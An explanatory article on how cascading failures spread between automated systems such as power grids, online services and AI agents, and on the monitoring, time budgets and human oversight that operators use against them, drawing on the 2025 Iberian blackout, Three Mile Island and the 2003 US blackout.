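# Tools that help human operators detect and respond to cascading failures of automated systems

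## How failures spread between automated systems, and what operators do about them

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence in which the failure of one system causes or worsens failures in others. Cascades occur in power grids, cloud computing services and chemical plants and, more recently, among AI programs that hand work to one another. These systems mostly run without moment-to-moment human control, but each usually has an operator, a person responsible for watching it and acting when it goes wrong. Operators' tools range from plain gauges and alarms to AI models that propose a diagnosis. All of them are meant to help operators get from the first sign of trouble to an action that stops the spread in time.

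Cascades cause much of the damage from power grid blackouts. *Development of a blackout events database for the European electrical power system* (2022) covers more than 500 blackouts, which Giovanni Sansavini's group at ETH Zurich compiled from grid operators' reports, scientific papers and the news. Cascades were the main mechanism in 32% of the entries but accounted for 66% of unserved demand and 75% of total outage time. If those percentages count the same events, the average cascade left about four times as much demand unserved as the average blackout of any other kind. The figures are preliminary, and small, unreported local outages are probably missing. Including them would widen the gap, because they would add many events but very little unserved demand. The same group published a study of European blackouts in *Joule* in October 2023.

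### Fault, error, failure, symptom

The vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, and an invented example can illustrate it. An online shop has a checkout page, a payment service and a customer database. For every payment, the payment service looks up the customer in the database and then runs a fraud check. The login page uses the same database. The payment service normally makes 300 lookups a second, and the database can handle 900.

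One evening the shop's engineers release a new version of the payment service with a wrong setting that makes fraud checks run one at a time instead of in parallel. This causes no trouble overnight, when there are few customers. At nine in the morning payments start to queue, and replies take longer than the checkout page's two-second limit. The page times out and retries up to three times. Each try begins with a new database lookup, so lookups rise from 300 to 1,200 a second. The database falls behind, and people who only wanted to log in get an error page.

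*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which engineers still use, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. The wrong setting is a fault, the cause of an error. It lay dormant all night and became active with the morning traffic. The growing queue inside the payment service is an error, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service, in this case when replies arrive too late. Many errors never cause a failure, because a spare component compensates for them or new data overwrites the bad value before anyone needs it.

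*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for running online services, defines a symptom as an observable manifestation of an error. In the shop, the most obvious symptom is the broken login page, which is two systems away from the wrong setting that caused it.

Avižienis and colleagues describe how a failure like this becomes a cascade. When system A fails, its failure acts as an external fault on system B, which relies on it, and the chain of fault, error and failure starts again inside B. They add that an external fault can harm B only if B already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the external one to cause harm. Nothing in the "healthy" database had broken, but it was vulnerable because it accepted every request, however many arrived. The checkout page's vulnerability was its rule to try three more times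 at once.

Deciding which of these was the cause takes judgement, because the taxonomy defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted, and they allow that several conditions may be jointly responsible. By this definition, the root cause in the shop would be the release, though a sensible engineer would also fix the retry rule.

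### Four ways of spreading

Failures spread most simply through dependency, when one system stops and another that needs it stops too. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, mention an outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, that disrupted airlines, payment systems and home appliances for several hours. Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence as a matter of degree, ranging from cases where any failure of one system brings down another to cases where no failure of the first can harm the second. They define trust as accepted dependence and note that people may accept it without thinking. A company may rely on a supplier's supplier without ever having decided to, and its operators may first learn of the dependence from an outage.

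Parts of a power grid depend on one another in the same way, and equipment that protects one component can disconnect it from others that rely on it. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* describes how several transformers in North Macedonia tripped, or disconnected automatically, on 18 May 2025 because the voltage was too high. The grid operator named low consumption and power flowing through the country as the probable cause of the high voltage. Losing the transformers weakened the grid, its networks eventually separated, and nearly 79% of the load was lost.

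Failures can also spread when load moves from one system to another. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives an example with two clusters of servers. Cluster A handles 1,000 requests a second. When cluster B fails, its traffic moves to A, which then receives 1,200. Servers in A run out of memory or processor time and begin to crash, so A completes well under 1,000 requests a second. The software that balances traffic then sends the overflow to the next cluster. All this may take only a couple of minutes because that software reacts quickly.

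Huang and colleagues describe a version of the same problem that operators knowingly build in. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that takes 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests go to the database. Companies routinely run services this way because it is cheaper.

Repeated requests can multiply the load on a server that is already overloaded. In a second example from Google, a server that can take 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and refuses 100. The callers resend those 100 a second later, on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300, and so on until the server may crash. Google says the example is simplified, but the problem gets worse in a real service, where requests pass through several layers and each layer may retry separately. If three layers each make up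 to four attempts, one customer's click can produce 64 requests at the bottom layer.

Such an overload can continue after its trigger has gone, because some effect inside the system sustains it. Huang and colleagues call this a metastable failure. In the invented shop, engineers could restore the old setting and still have an outage, because the overloaded database slows payments, slow payments cause retries, and the retries keep the database overloaded. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found this pattern at 11 organisations, and in at least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they studied. Companies tend to publish reports on their most severe outages, so that proportion may not apply to ordinary ones.

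The last way failures spread, when a system accepts wrong data as input, looks quite different to an operator. Suppose a currency feed drops a decimal point. The pricing system reads the rate, recalculates ten thousand prices and passes them to a system that orders stock. Every component responds promptly, no queue grows and nothing crashes, so a monitor that measures speed and load doesn't detect the problem. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) raise this concern about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An agent that plans using a faulty model's output carries the mistake into its decisions. They propose checkpoints between layers, where an output must pass a test before the next layer may use it, and a very uncertain output goes to a person. Their paper is a research agenda and not a record of incidents, so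 it shows how such failures could happen but not how often they do.

Real cascades mix these routes. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises a 49-member expert panel's findings on the power loss in continental Spain and Portugal. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how voltage was regulated. It had months to search and did not find a single origin that operators could have looked for that afternoon.

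### From noticing to confirming

An operator facing a cascade has to notice it, interpret it, find its origin, choose a response, act, and confirm that the action worked. Most of the tools use telemetry (the measurements, logs and request records a system emits about itself), but different tools use it for different steps.

| Step | In the invented shop | Tools that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Logins are failing | Monitoring displays; alarms |
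| Interpret | Payments are slow too, and database lookups have quadrupled | Overview screens; software that groups related alarms |
| Locate | Most lookups are repeats from the payment service, which changed last night | Dependency maps; traces that follow one request from system to system; records of recent changes; software that ranks likely origins |
| Decide | Stop the retries first, then undo the release | Written procedures; simulations; software recommendations |
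| Act | Refuse some payment requests; restore the old version | Controls for shedding load, isolating a component or reverting a change |
| Confirm | Logins succeed, payments are quick, the queue is empty | The same measurements again; test purchases |

Zhao and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, into detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Confirming recovery deserves a separate step because it is easy to skip. In their example, which is much like the shop, restarting part of a payment service lowers response times for a while but doesn't fix the fault. They count recovery as complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

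The steps do not always come in this order. Google traces one outage through a chain of nine links, from a badly tuned memory setting in one program, through a shrinking cache, to a crash in a different program that may well belong to a different team. Google thinks operators are unlikely to fully diagnose such a chain during the outage. They therefore often have to act before they have located the fault, for instance by cutting traffic to buy time. But every action changes the system, and with it the evidence for the next decision. For example, a restart that restores the service may also erase the state that would have explained the failure.

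### Situation awareness

All of this depends on the operator having a reasonably accurate picture of the system. Designers of control rooms and cockpits still use the account of that picture in Endsley (1995), *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives her definition in three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will probably do next.

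The shop's operator reaches the first level on seeing 1,200 lookups a second instead of the usual 300. At the second level, the operator realises that the extra 900 are repeats and not new customers. At the third, the operator expects the overload to persist even after someone corrects the setting, and so plans to stop the retries as well. An operator who reaches only the first level might see every number on the screen, conclude that it is a busy morning, and add servers to the checkout page, which would send even more requests to the database. The third level is important in a cascade because the system's state has usually changed by the time a person has understood it.

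Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of this a person can manage. Another display may make more information available to an operator but reduce how much they can understand.

### Who does which part

Software can take over some of this work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate independently and to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The shop might fully automate the gathering of information, use a program to rank suspected causes, and leave the choice of action to a person, who presses a button that reverts the release on forty servers at once. Describing the whole arrangement as "automated" or "manual" would tell a new operator very little.

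Most of the newest tools currently leave changes to running systems to people. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sorted them by what evaluators had tested them doing. Fourteen gave advice that a person then judged and carried out. Six could investigate by themselves but change nothing. Only two could alter a running system, both within tight limits, and neither came with a controlled comparison from live service showing that it improved outcomes.

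Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. When software gathers and analyses information and recommends actions, the operator's job becomes checking those recommendations. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the absence of any, instead of checking for oneself.

How much that hazard matters depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the shop's software can move all traffic to a standby database. In one design, a person must approve each such action, and engineers often call that person "in the loop". If the operator is busy or unsure, the traffic does not move and the overload keeps growing. In the other design, the software acts while a person "on the loop" watches and may intervene. If that operator is busy, the traffic moves whether or not it should. Requiring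 approval guards against bad actions but causes delay. Watching without approving avoids the delay, but it guards against a bad action only if the person can see what is happening, judge it and reach a working control before the action is complete. An operator who needs a minute to read the screen cannot use it to stop a bad move that takes ten seconds.

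## Deciding which failures people can stop in time

Before choosing displays or alarms, a designer has to decide which failures to leave to the operator and which to leave to automatic protection, a mechanism that disconnects, limits or stops a system without waiting for a person. The choice depends first on the time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. Some time budgets are too short for any person, however skilled or well equipped.

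### The time-budget test

An operator has to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it. The system then needs time to respond. All of this must fit within the budget:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system response ≤ time budget

In a hypothetical example, the operators of an online service need 2 minutes to notice a problem, 10 to diagnose it, 3 to decide what to do and 5 to act, for a total of 20 minutes. The service takes another 2 minutes to respond, which brings the total to 22.

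| Time budget | Result | Who should stop the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Over 21 minutes late | Automatic protection, with a faster remedy |
| 15 minutes | 7 minutes late | A person only if preparation saves at least 7 minutes |
| 2 hours | 98 minutes to spare | A person, if the slowest plausible response also fits |

Better displays cannot help if operators have only 30 seconds to stop a failure and the service takes two minutes to respond to what they do. Even an operator who acted instantly would be too late, and so would software that took the same action. The designer needs a faster remedy, such as refusing requests instead of starting more servers, or has to prevent the failure.

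The 15-minute budget gives designers more options. A tool that cut diagnosis from 10 minutes to 3 would bring the total to exactly 15, with no margin. The company could also let operators take certain actions before they have a diagnosis, or use software to give them more time. In the invented shop, for instance, software could cap retries within seconds, which would lengthen the budget enough for an engineer to spend twenty minutes deciding whether to undo the release.

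A response can use up nearly all of a two-hour limit on a bad night, even if the average response takes only 22 minutes. The operator is busy with another problem and takes 20 minutes to notice this one. Diagnosis takes 60 minutes because the specialist is asleep, approval takes 15, the action takes 15, and the service takes 5 to respond, for a total of 115 minutes. If the limit were 90 minutes, the average would still look safe, but the response on the bad night would come too late, and quick responses on other nights would not repair the harm.

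Delays also tend to occur together. A cascade that hides the first sign among other alarms also makes diagnosis harder and keeps the specialists busy, so a designer can't count on quick detection to make up for slow diagnosis. It is safer to compare the slowest plausible response with the shortest plausible time available to stop the failure.

Some harms have no single deadline. In 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm's losses grew by the minute. In such cases, the time people have to respond depends on how much loss the firm could survive.

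### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had minutes to deal with one problem and seconds for the other.

In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the European grid twice, from about 12:03 to 12:07 and from about 12:19 to 12:21. Operators had good reason to take these oscillations seriously. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, describe how swings on the lines between California and Oregon in August 1996 grew from about 25 megawatts to 1,600 in about seventy seconds and blacked out much of western North America.

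The Spanish and French grid operators had a common protocol for this. They cut exports from Spain to France, switched in 11 transmission lines in Spain and changed the control mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping, a measure of how quickly swings die away, rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and about 4% in the second. Both times the swings subsided within minutes. The operators presumably managed this partly because the protocol had settled much of the diagnosis and decision in advance.

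The same measures raised the voltage. Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is live and also absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. Switching in more lines therefore added reactive power, and lower flows reduced the amount absorbed. The expert panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the rise a natural result of the measures and notes that voltages remained within the operating range.

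Spain's operators could lower voltages with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Low voltages during the oscillations had forced them to disconnect some of these, and each reconnection required a manual decision and time to carry it out. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. The oscillations had stopped by then, and voltages on the 400-kilovolt network had settled below 420 kilovolts.

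Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts. They ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt of output. The cut therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption. Then a transformer near Granada tripped, which removed another 165 megavars at once. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, making the next more likely.

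| Time | Event | Seconds since the first transformer trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada trips, with 355 megawatts of generation | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of the continent | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links with France disconnect | 24 |

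### What operators could still have changed

Nobody in a control room could have stopped the cascade in those 24 seconds. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's final report found manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only automatic control by generators, direct-current links or STATCOMs could have limited the voltage rise that quickly. STATCOMs are electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within about a tenth of a second.

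Operators had more time if the count starts from an earlier sign. From 12:32:00, when voltages began their final climb, they had 81 seconds until the links with France disconnected. From the end of the second oscillation they had about eleven minutes, and from the first significant voltage variations of the day, at 10:30, about two hours. Operators can do some manual switching in eleven minutes, and ENTSO-E credits reactor connections with helping to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. They might have returned more of the idle reactors to service in that time, but the panel's published summary does not establish that these alone would have been enough.

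But early signs are also weak. At 12:25 an operator would have seen voltages within limits and two oscillations that had been successfully dealt with. An operator who treated every such moment as the start of a blackout would intervene on many ordinary days, and interventions have side effects, as the damping measures did. A designer should therefore measure the time available to respond from the point when an operator on shift could recognise a reason to act, which is usually later than the first sign an investigator can find afterwards.

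Operators also lacked information that would have helped them interpret the earlier signs. According to the trade publication pv magazine's report on the panel's findings, they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were delivering. Spanish rules had large conventional generators calculate their own reactive power from a formula. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, did not calculate what each generator should have delivered until afterwards, for payments and monthly reports. On the morning of the blackout, several generators matched that calculated amount in fewer than 75% of samples. The operators on shift could influence the reactors and the trade-off between damping and voltage, but they could hardly make up for the shortfall without being able to see it.

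Companies and regulators had years to deal with the rest. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. The rules also let renewable plants run without responding to voltage, and some plants had protection that disconnected them at voltages they were required to withstand. The trade magazine POWER reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

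How much blame this implies is disputed. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* describes conditions that day as challenging but says they should not have been unmanageable. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica insisted that it "did not fail" and that the report contains no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. The panel did not assign liability. Regardless of who is right, any remedy that depended on a human decision required that decision before 12:32:57.

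### When automatic protection makes things worse

Automatic protection can worsen a failure that moves too fast for people to stop. Spain had plenty of such protection before the Iberian outage. An overvoltage relay protects its own plant by disconnecting it from a grid whose voltage is too high, but the plant then stops absorbing any reactive power it had been taking from the grid, which can endanger the grid. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), overvoltage protection caused some of the trips, although the panel could not establish the cause of most of them. POWER adds that some plants tripped instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

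The wider defence plans also worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. They shed load automatically when the grid's frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation, but this cascade began with high voltage. Shedding load reduces the power flowing through the lines, which tends to raise voltage further, and Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of load among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute.

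Speed is only one reason to choose automatic protection. Someone must also be able to specify the dangerous condition beforehand, measure it in the right place, and name a response that helps the whole system. Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, which is normal. Relays often measure on the other side of a transformer or inside the plant, where the voltage may be much closer to the trip setting and the control room usually has no reading. The harm from a mistaken trip matters too. If software wrongly caps retries in the shop, a few customers have to press a button again, so engineers can set it to act on slight evidence. Disconnecting a power station by mistake does far more harm, so its protection should require stronger evidence.

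People and automatic protection can also handle different stages of the same failure, with the person acting before it starts. Albustami and Taha propose software that scores each event that might come next, such as the loss of a plant. For every relay, it calculates how far the voltage would rise before slower controls could respond, and divides that rise by the relay's remaining margin. In a hypothetical case, a relay trips at 440 kilovolts and now reads 430. An event that would add 6 kilovolts scores 0.6 and would not trip the relay, while one that would add 12 scores 1.2 and would trip it if the rise outlasted any built-in delay. An operator who saw the 1.2 could connect a reactor to lower the voltage while everything was still running. In the researchers' simulations, which included a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the software flagged every event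 that led to a second trip within the relays' time window. However, it needs data on the relays' settings and what they measure, and where those data are too poor, it can only report that it cannot confirm the plant will stay connected.

Calculating in advance would also help operators choose a remedy. In a model of the 1996 western grid, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues removed three parallel lines one at a time. Losing either of two lines cut damping from 4.8% to about 2%. Losing the third brought it to minus 4%, which means that swings would grow instead of dying away. Engineers can work out beforehand which line matters most and write it into the procedure, because an operator has no time to do so during an oscillation.

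Budgets of a few minutes are the hardest to assign. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line. A couple of minutes later, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), an unexpected drop in generation led to growing overloads elsewhere. The invented team, which takes 22 minutes to respond, would only just have noticed the broken wire by then. A team with a rehearsed procedure might have used those minutes to act, as the Spanish and French operators did against the oscillations. But a designer who relies on that needs evidence that the team can do it under difficult conditions.

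### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

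These duties do not yet apply, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no response time. A provider could supply clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button for a system whose failures do their damage in 24 seconds. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "effective" oversight, but an engineer can use the time-budget test to check whether an operator could act in time. The Act also covers only AI systems. A relay that trips at a fixed voltage isn't one, so Article 14 would not have governed the devices that disconnected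 plants in Spain.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the article's purpose as mitigating the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Doing so is difficult for a person during a cascade, because the failures that get past the safeguards may leave the least time to respond.

### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies give people a task they cannot perform. People asked to check an algorithm's recommendations often accept bad ones and override good ones. Worse, he argued, the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because a human appears to be guarding against mistakes, and they leave that person to take the blame. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all,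 and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting the algorithm into service.

He was writing about decisions such as whether to release a defendant or grant a benefit, for which officials usually have far longer than a grid operator has in a cascade. If people with hours to think still fail to catch errors, then passing the time-budget test is necessary but not sufficient for people to stop a failure.

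The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to a decision does not by itself improve the outcome. The paper describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but often followed a risk-scoring program.

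The EDPS paper sets out what oversight needs to address such failures. Operators must have enough time to react and an interface that supports quick intervention. They also need real authority, unlike the advisory group for England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, which had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. The system should halt or modify its actions when conditions go beyond what its designers intended, and call in a person if there is time. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

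Gaube and colleagues add that oversight should be judged by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control over the system to do so. They also divide oversight by timescale. One person may correct single outputs as they appear, others may review the system's behaviour over days or weeks and redesign it, and compliance staff may enforce the rules. On this account, a system can have human oversight even if nobody could catch a particular failure in progress.

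The conditions address Green's complaint that the rules simply assume oversight will work. Designers can use them to check that assumption, and some plans will fail. For example, a person who needs 20 minutes to understand an action but must approve it within 30 seconds does not have enough time to react. That plan should not go ahead, even if the person's job description includes oversight.

People who meet all the conditions may still miss errors. The radiologists had the expertise and were free to disagree with the software, and many still went along with it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective. They are right to require evidence that overseers reduce harm, but severe cascades are too rare to provide much of it. The blackout in Spain and Portugal was Europe's most severe in over 20 years. Control rooms therefore have to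 rely on substitutes, such as timing operators' responses to unexpected faults in exercises.

When a failure is too fast for people to stop, the better reply to Green is to move oversight to a slower timescale. People could have checked relay settings and the rules for renewable plants months before April 2025, but having the time did not ensure that they did. Enlit reports that the panel found earlier cases in Spain of mismatches between expected and delivered reactive power. When a failure leaves only seconds to respond, a company should not count on an overseer to stop it. It can still name the person responsible for the automatic protection, give that person the authority to change the settings, and set a date for the next check.

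## Choosing what to monitor across connected systems

Spain's grid operators could not see the shortfall in reactive power as it happened, and gaps in monitoring like this are common where systems meet. Each team usually monitors its own equipment, such as a database or a network, but a cascade spreads through the connections between them. To stop a cascade, operators need readings from those connections, which someone has to identify beforehand.

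### Building a dependency map

A dependency map is a diagram or table showing the systems behind a service and what each one relies on. The engineers of the invented shop could start with something a customer wants to do, such as pay, and work backwards. The checkout page needs the payment service, which needs the customer database and a card processor run by another company. For each dependency, they ask what would happen if it stopped, slowed down or sent wrong data. Teams tend to plan for stoppages and forget slowdowns, although slow replies set off the retries in the shop.

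The map should also record who runs the system on the far side of each connection, how to reach them at night, what the fallback is, and how long the near side can manage without the far side, which is the time operators have to respond.

No single source gives a complete map of how systems depend on one another. Design documents go out of date. Traffic records show which systems actually contact one another, but only during the period they cover, so they miss a yearly tax report or a standby system that has never had to take over. They also miss things that systems share without exchanging messages, such as a power supply. Two network lines from different companies may run through the same trench, where one digger can cut both. The people who maintain the equipment can fill some of these gaps. The most convincing evidence comes from switching something off in a test and seeing what else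 stops.

The map should also include the operators' own tools. If the shop's engineers log in to their controls through the customer database, an overload could lock them out of the controls they need to relieve it.

### What to measure at each connection

Google's handbook recommends four measurements for any service with users: how long replies take, how many requests arrive, how many fail, and how close the service is to its limit. In a cascade, these are most useful when operators take them on both sides of a connection. Suppose the payment service counts 1,000 lookups sent in a minute and the database counts 940 received. Sixty were lost on the way, which operators couldn't tell from either count alone. If both sides count 1,000 lookups but the payment service gets only 940 replies, the trouble is in the database or on the way back.

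| Connection in the invented shop | On the near side | On the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout page to payment service | First attempts and retries, counted separately; time-outs | Requests received; length of the queue |
| Payment service to database | Lookups sent; reply times | Lookups received from each caller; spare capacity |
| Payment service to card processor | Charges sent; replies received | Charges received and completed, from the processor's own records |
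| Currency feed to pricing system | Size of each change; age of the latest rate | Rate sent; the same rate from a second feed |

The right measurement depends on how a failure would spread. Counting retries separately from new requests lets operators distinguish an overload from ordinary heavy demand. If load could shift from one system to another, operators need to know each system's spare capacity. Two identical servers each running at 60% of capacity look healthy, but if one failed, the other would need to run at 120% to do the work of both. If wrong data could spread, operators need to check the data itself, for example by comparing each new currency rate with the previous one.

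### Metrics, logs and traces

Software teams collect most of their telemetry in three forms. One is metrics, which are numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as lookups per second. Metrics take little storage, so teams can keep them for years, and they show clearly when something changed, but they hide individual cases. If 99% of payments take a tenth of a second and 1% take ten seconds, the average is about a fifth of a second. That looks excellent, even though one customer in a hundred has probably given up. Teams therefore record the slowest response times as well as the average.

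A log is a program's written record of events, for example that the fraud check for a particular order timed out. It can hold details that nobody thought to count. But a program logs only what its developers chose to record, and a frozen program writes nothing, which leaves a gap that looks like a quiet period. Clocks on different machines also disagree slightly, so entries from two systems may appear in the wrong order, which can make an effect look like a cause in a cascade.

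A trace follows one request from system to system. Each system passes on the same identifying number and records when it started and finished. A trace of one payment in the shop would show four lookups where there should be one, which the database's own metrics could not reveal. The trace ends at the first system that does not pass the number on, often one belonging to a supplier. Companies also tend to keep only a sample of traces because of the cost. If the shop keeps one in 1,000 and twenty payments fail, there is a 2% chance that it has a trace of any of them. Traces are little help with physical equipment, since a transformer can heat up without receiving a request.

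### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Any of these readings can mislead operators if it shows what a system was told to do rather than what it did. This happened on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. Seconds later, when the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system cut the power that held the valve open, and a light on the control panel went out. The operators mistakenly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

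In the Three Mile Island accident, the indicator light for a relief valve showed only whether the valve had power. The valve had stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to the President's Commission on the accident (1979). The operators believed the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and much of the reactor core melted.

The operators had other evidence about the valve. The pipe beyond it was hot, but the valve had been leaking for some time before the accident, so the heat seemed normal. Gauges on the tank that collected the escaping water would also have helped, but they were on a panel behind the main one, out of the operators' sight. A second measurement protects against a misleading first one only if operators can see it and its usual reading reflects a system that is working properly. American regulators later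 required plants to show the actual position of such valves.

Many software status indicators show only that a command was sent. When an online shop's engineers undo a release on forty servers, the release tool may report success once it has sent forty instructions. To find out whether the change took effect, the tool has to check which version each server is running. A server can run the right version and still refuse requests, so engineers should also measure whether payments go through to confirm recovery.

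### Stale readings and dead monitors

Many displays keep showing the last value they received after the data stop arriving. That value may be wrong, but a frozen reading of 300 lookups a second looks the same as a current one. Each reading should therefore show when it was measured, rather than when the screen last redrew, because a screen can redraw without new data. Once a value is too old to act on, the display should grey it out or remove it.

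A check from the user's side doesn't depend on what the internal systems report. The shop could run a program outside its own network that logs in as a test customer every minute and buys something. On the morning of the overload, this program would have received the same error page as everyone else. But it tests only the route its own requests take. If the test customer's details are cached, the program may log in successfully while real customers can't, so it should vary its accounts and locations.

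Monitoring software can also stop, and the operator then sees no alarms, just as when every system is working normally. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal to a separate receiver, which raises an alarm when the signal stops. The receiver needs its own power and network connection, or the same failure may disable both. A heartbeat from the computer that runs the alarm software shows only that the computer is on, so it is better to feed the software a harmless false reading every minute and check that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. If the receiver waits for three missed signals, it takes two to three minutes to detect that the monitoring has stopped, and a designer has to include that delay in the detection time.

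### FirstEnergy's alarms, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, on power lines run by the utility FirstEnergy. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by a joint US and Canadian government task force, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and the operators received no further alarms. GE Energy, which made the software, later traced the stall to two parts of the program writing to the same data at once.

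| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The software produces its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that tripped and reconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry for it |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the stalled software moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms stay dead |
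| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:42 | The third line has just tripped; an operator tells the computer staff that something is wrong with the alarms |

The operators had worked for nearly an hour and a half without knowing that their alarms had stopped working. The failover made matters worse by copying the stalled program to the backup intact. The server failures also slowed the operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds but now took up to 59 seconds.

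A monitor paged the computer staff when the main server failed, and they restarted the server and saw that it was running. But they did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through, and the operators did not know that a server had failed. A test alarm sent through the software every minute would have exposed the stall by about 14:17, well before the first line tripped. Even a display of the time since the last alarm might have made an operator suspicious.

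The task force concluded that operators could have averted the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another line tripped at 16:05. They had an hour after the first line was lost, but for the first 37 minutes they did not know that anything was wrong with their alarms. Working alarms would not have guaranteed success, since the operators still had more than twenty minutes after 15:42, and the task force also blamed overgrown trees and a poor understanding of the grid's weaknesses. In those last twenty minutes, however, the operators had to piece together the state of the grid largely from telephone calls.

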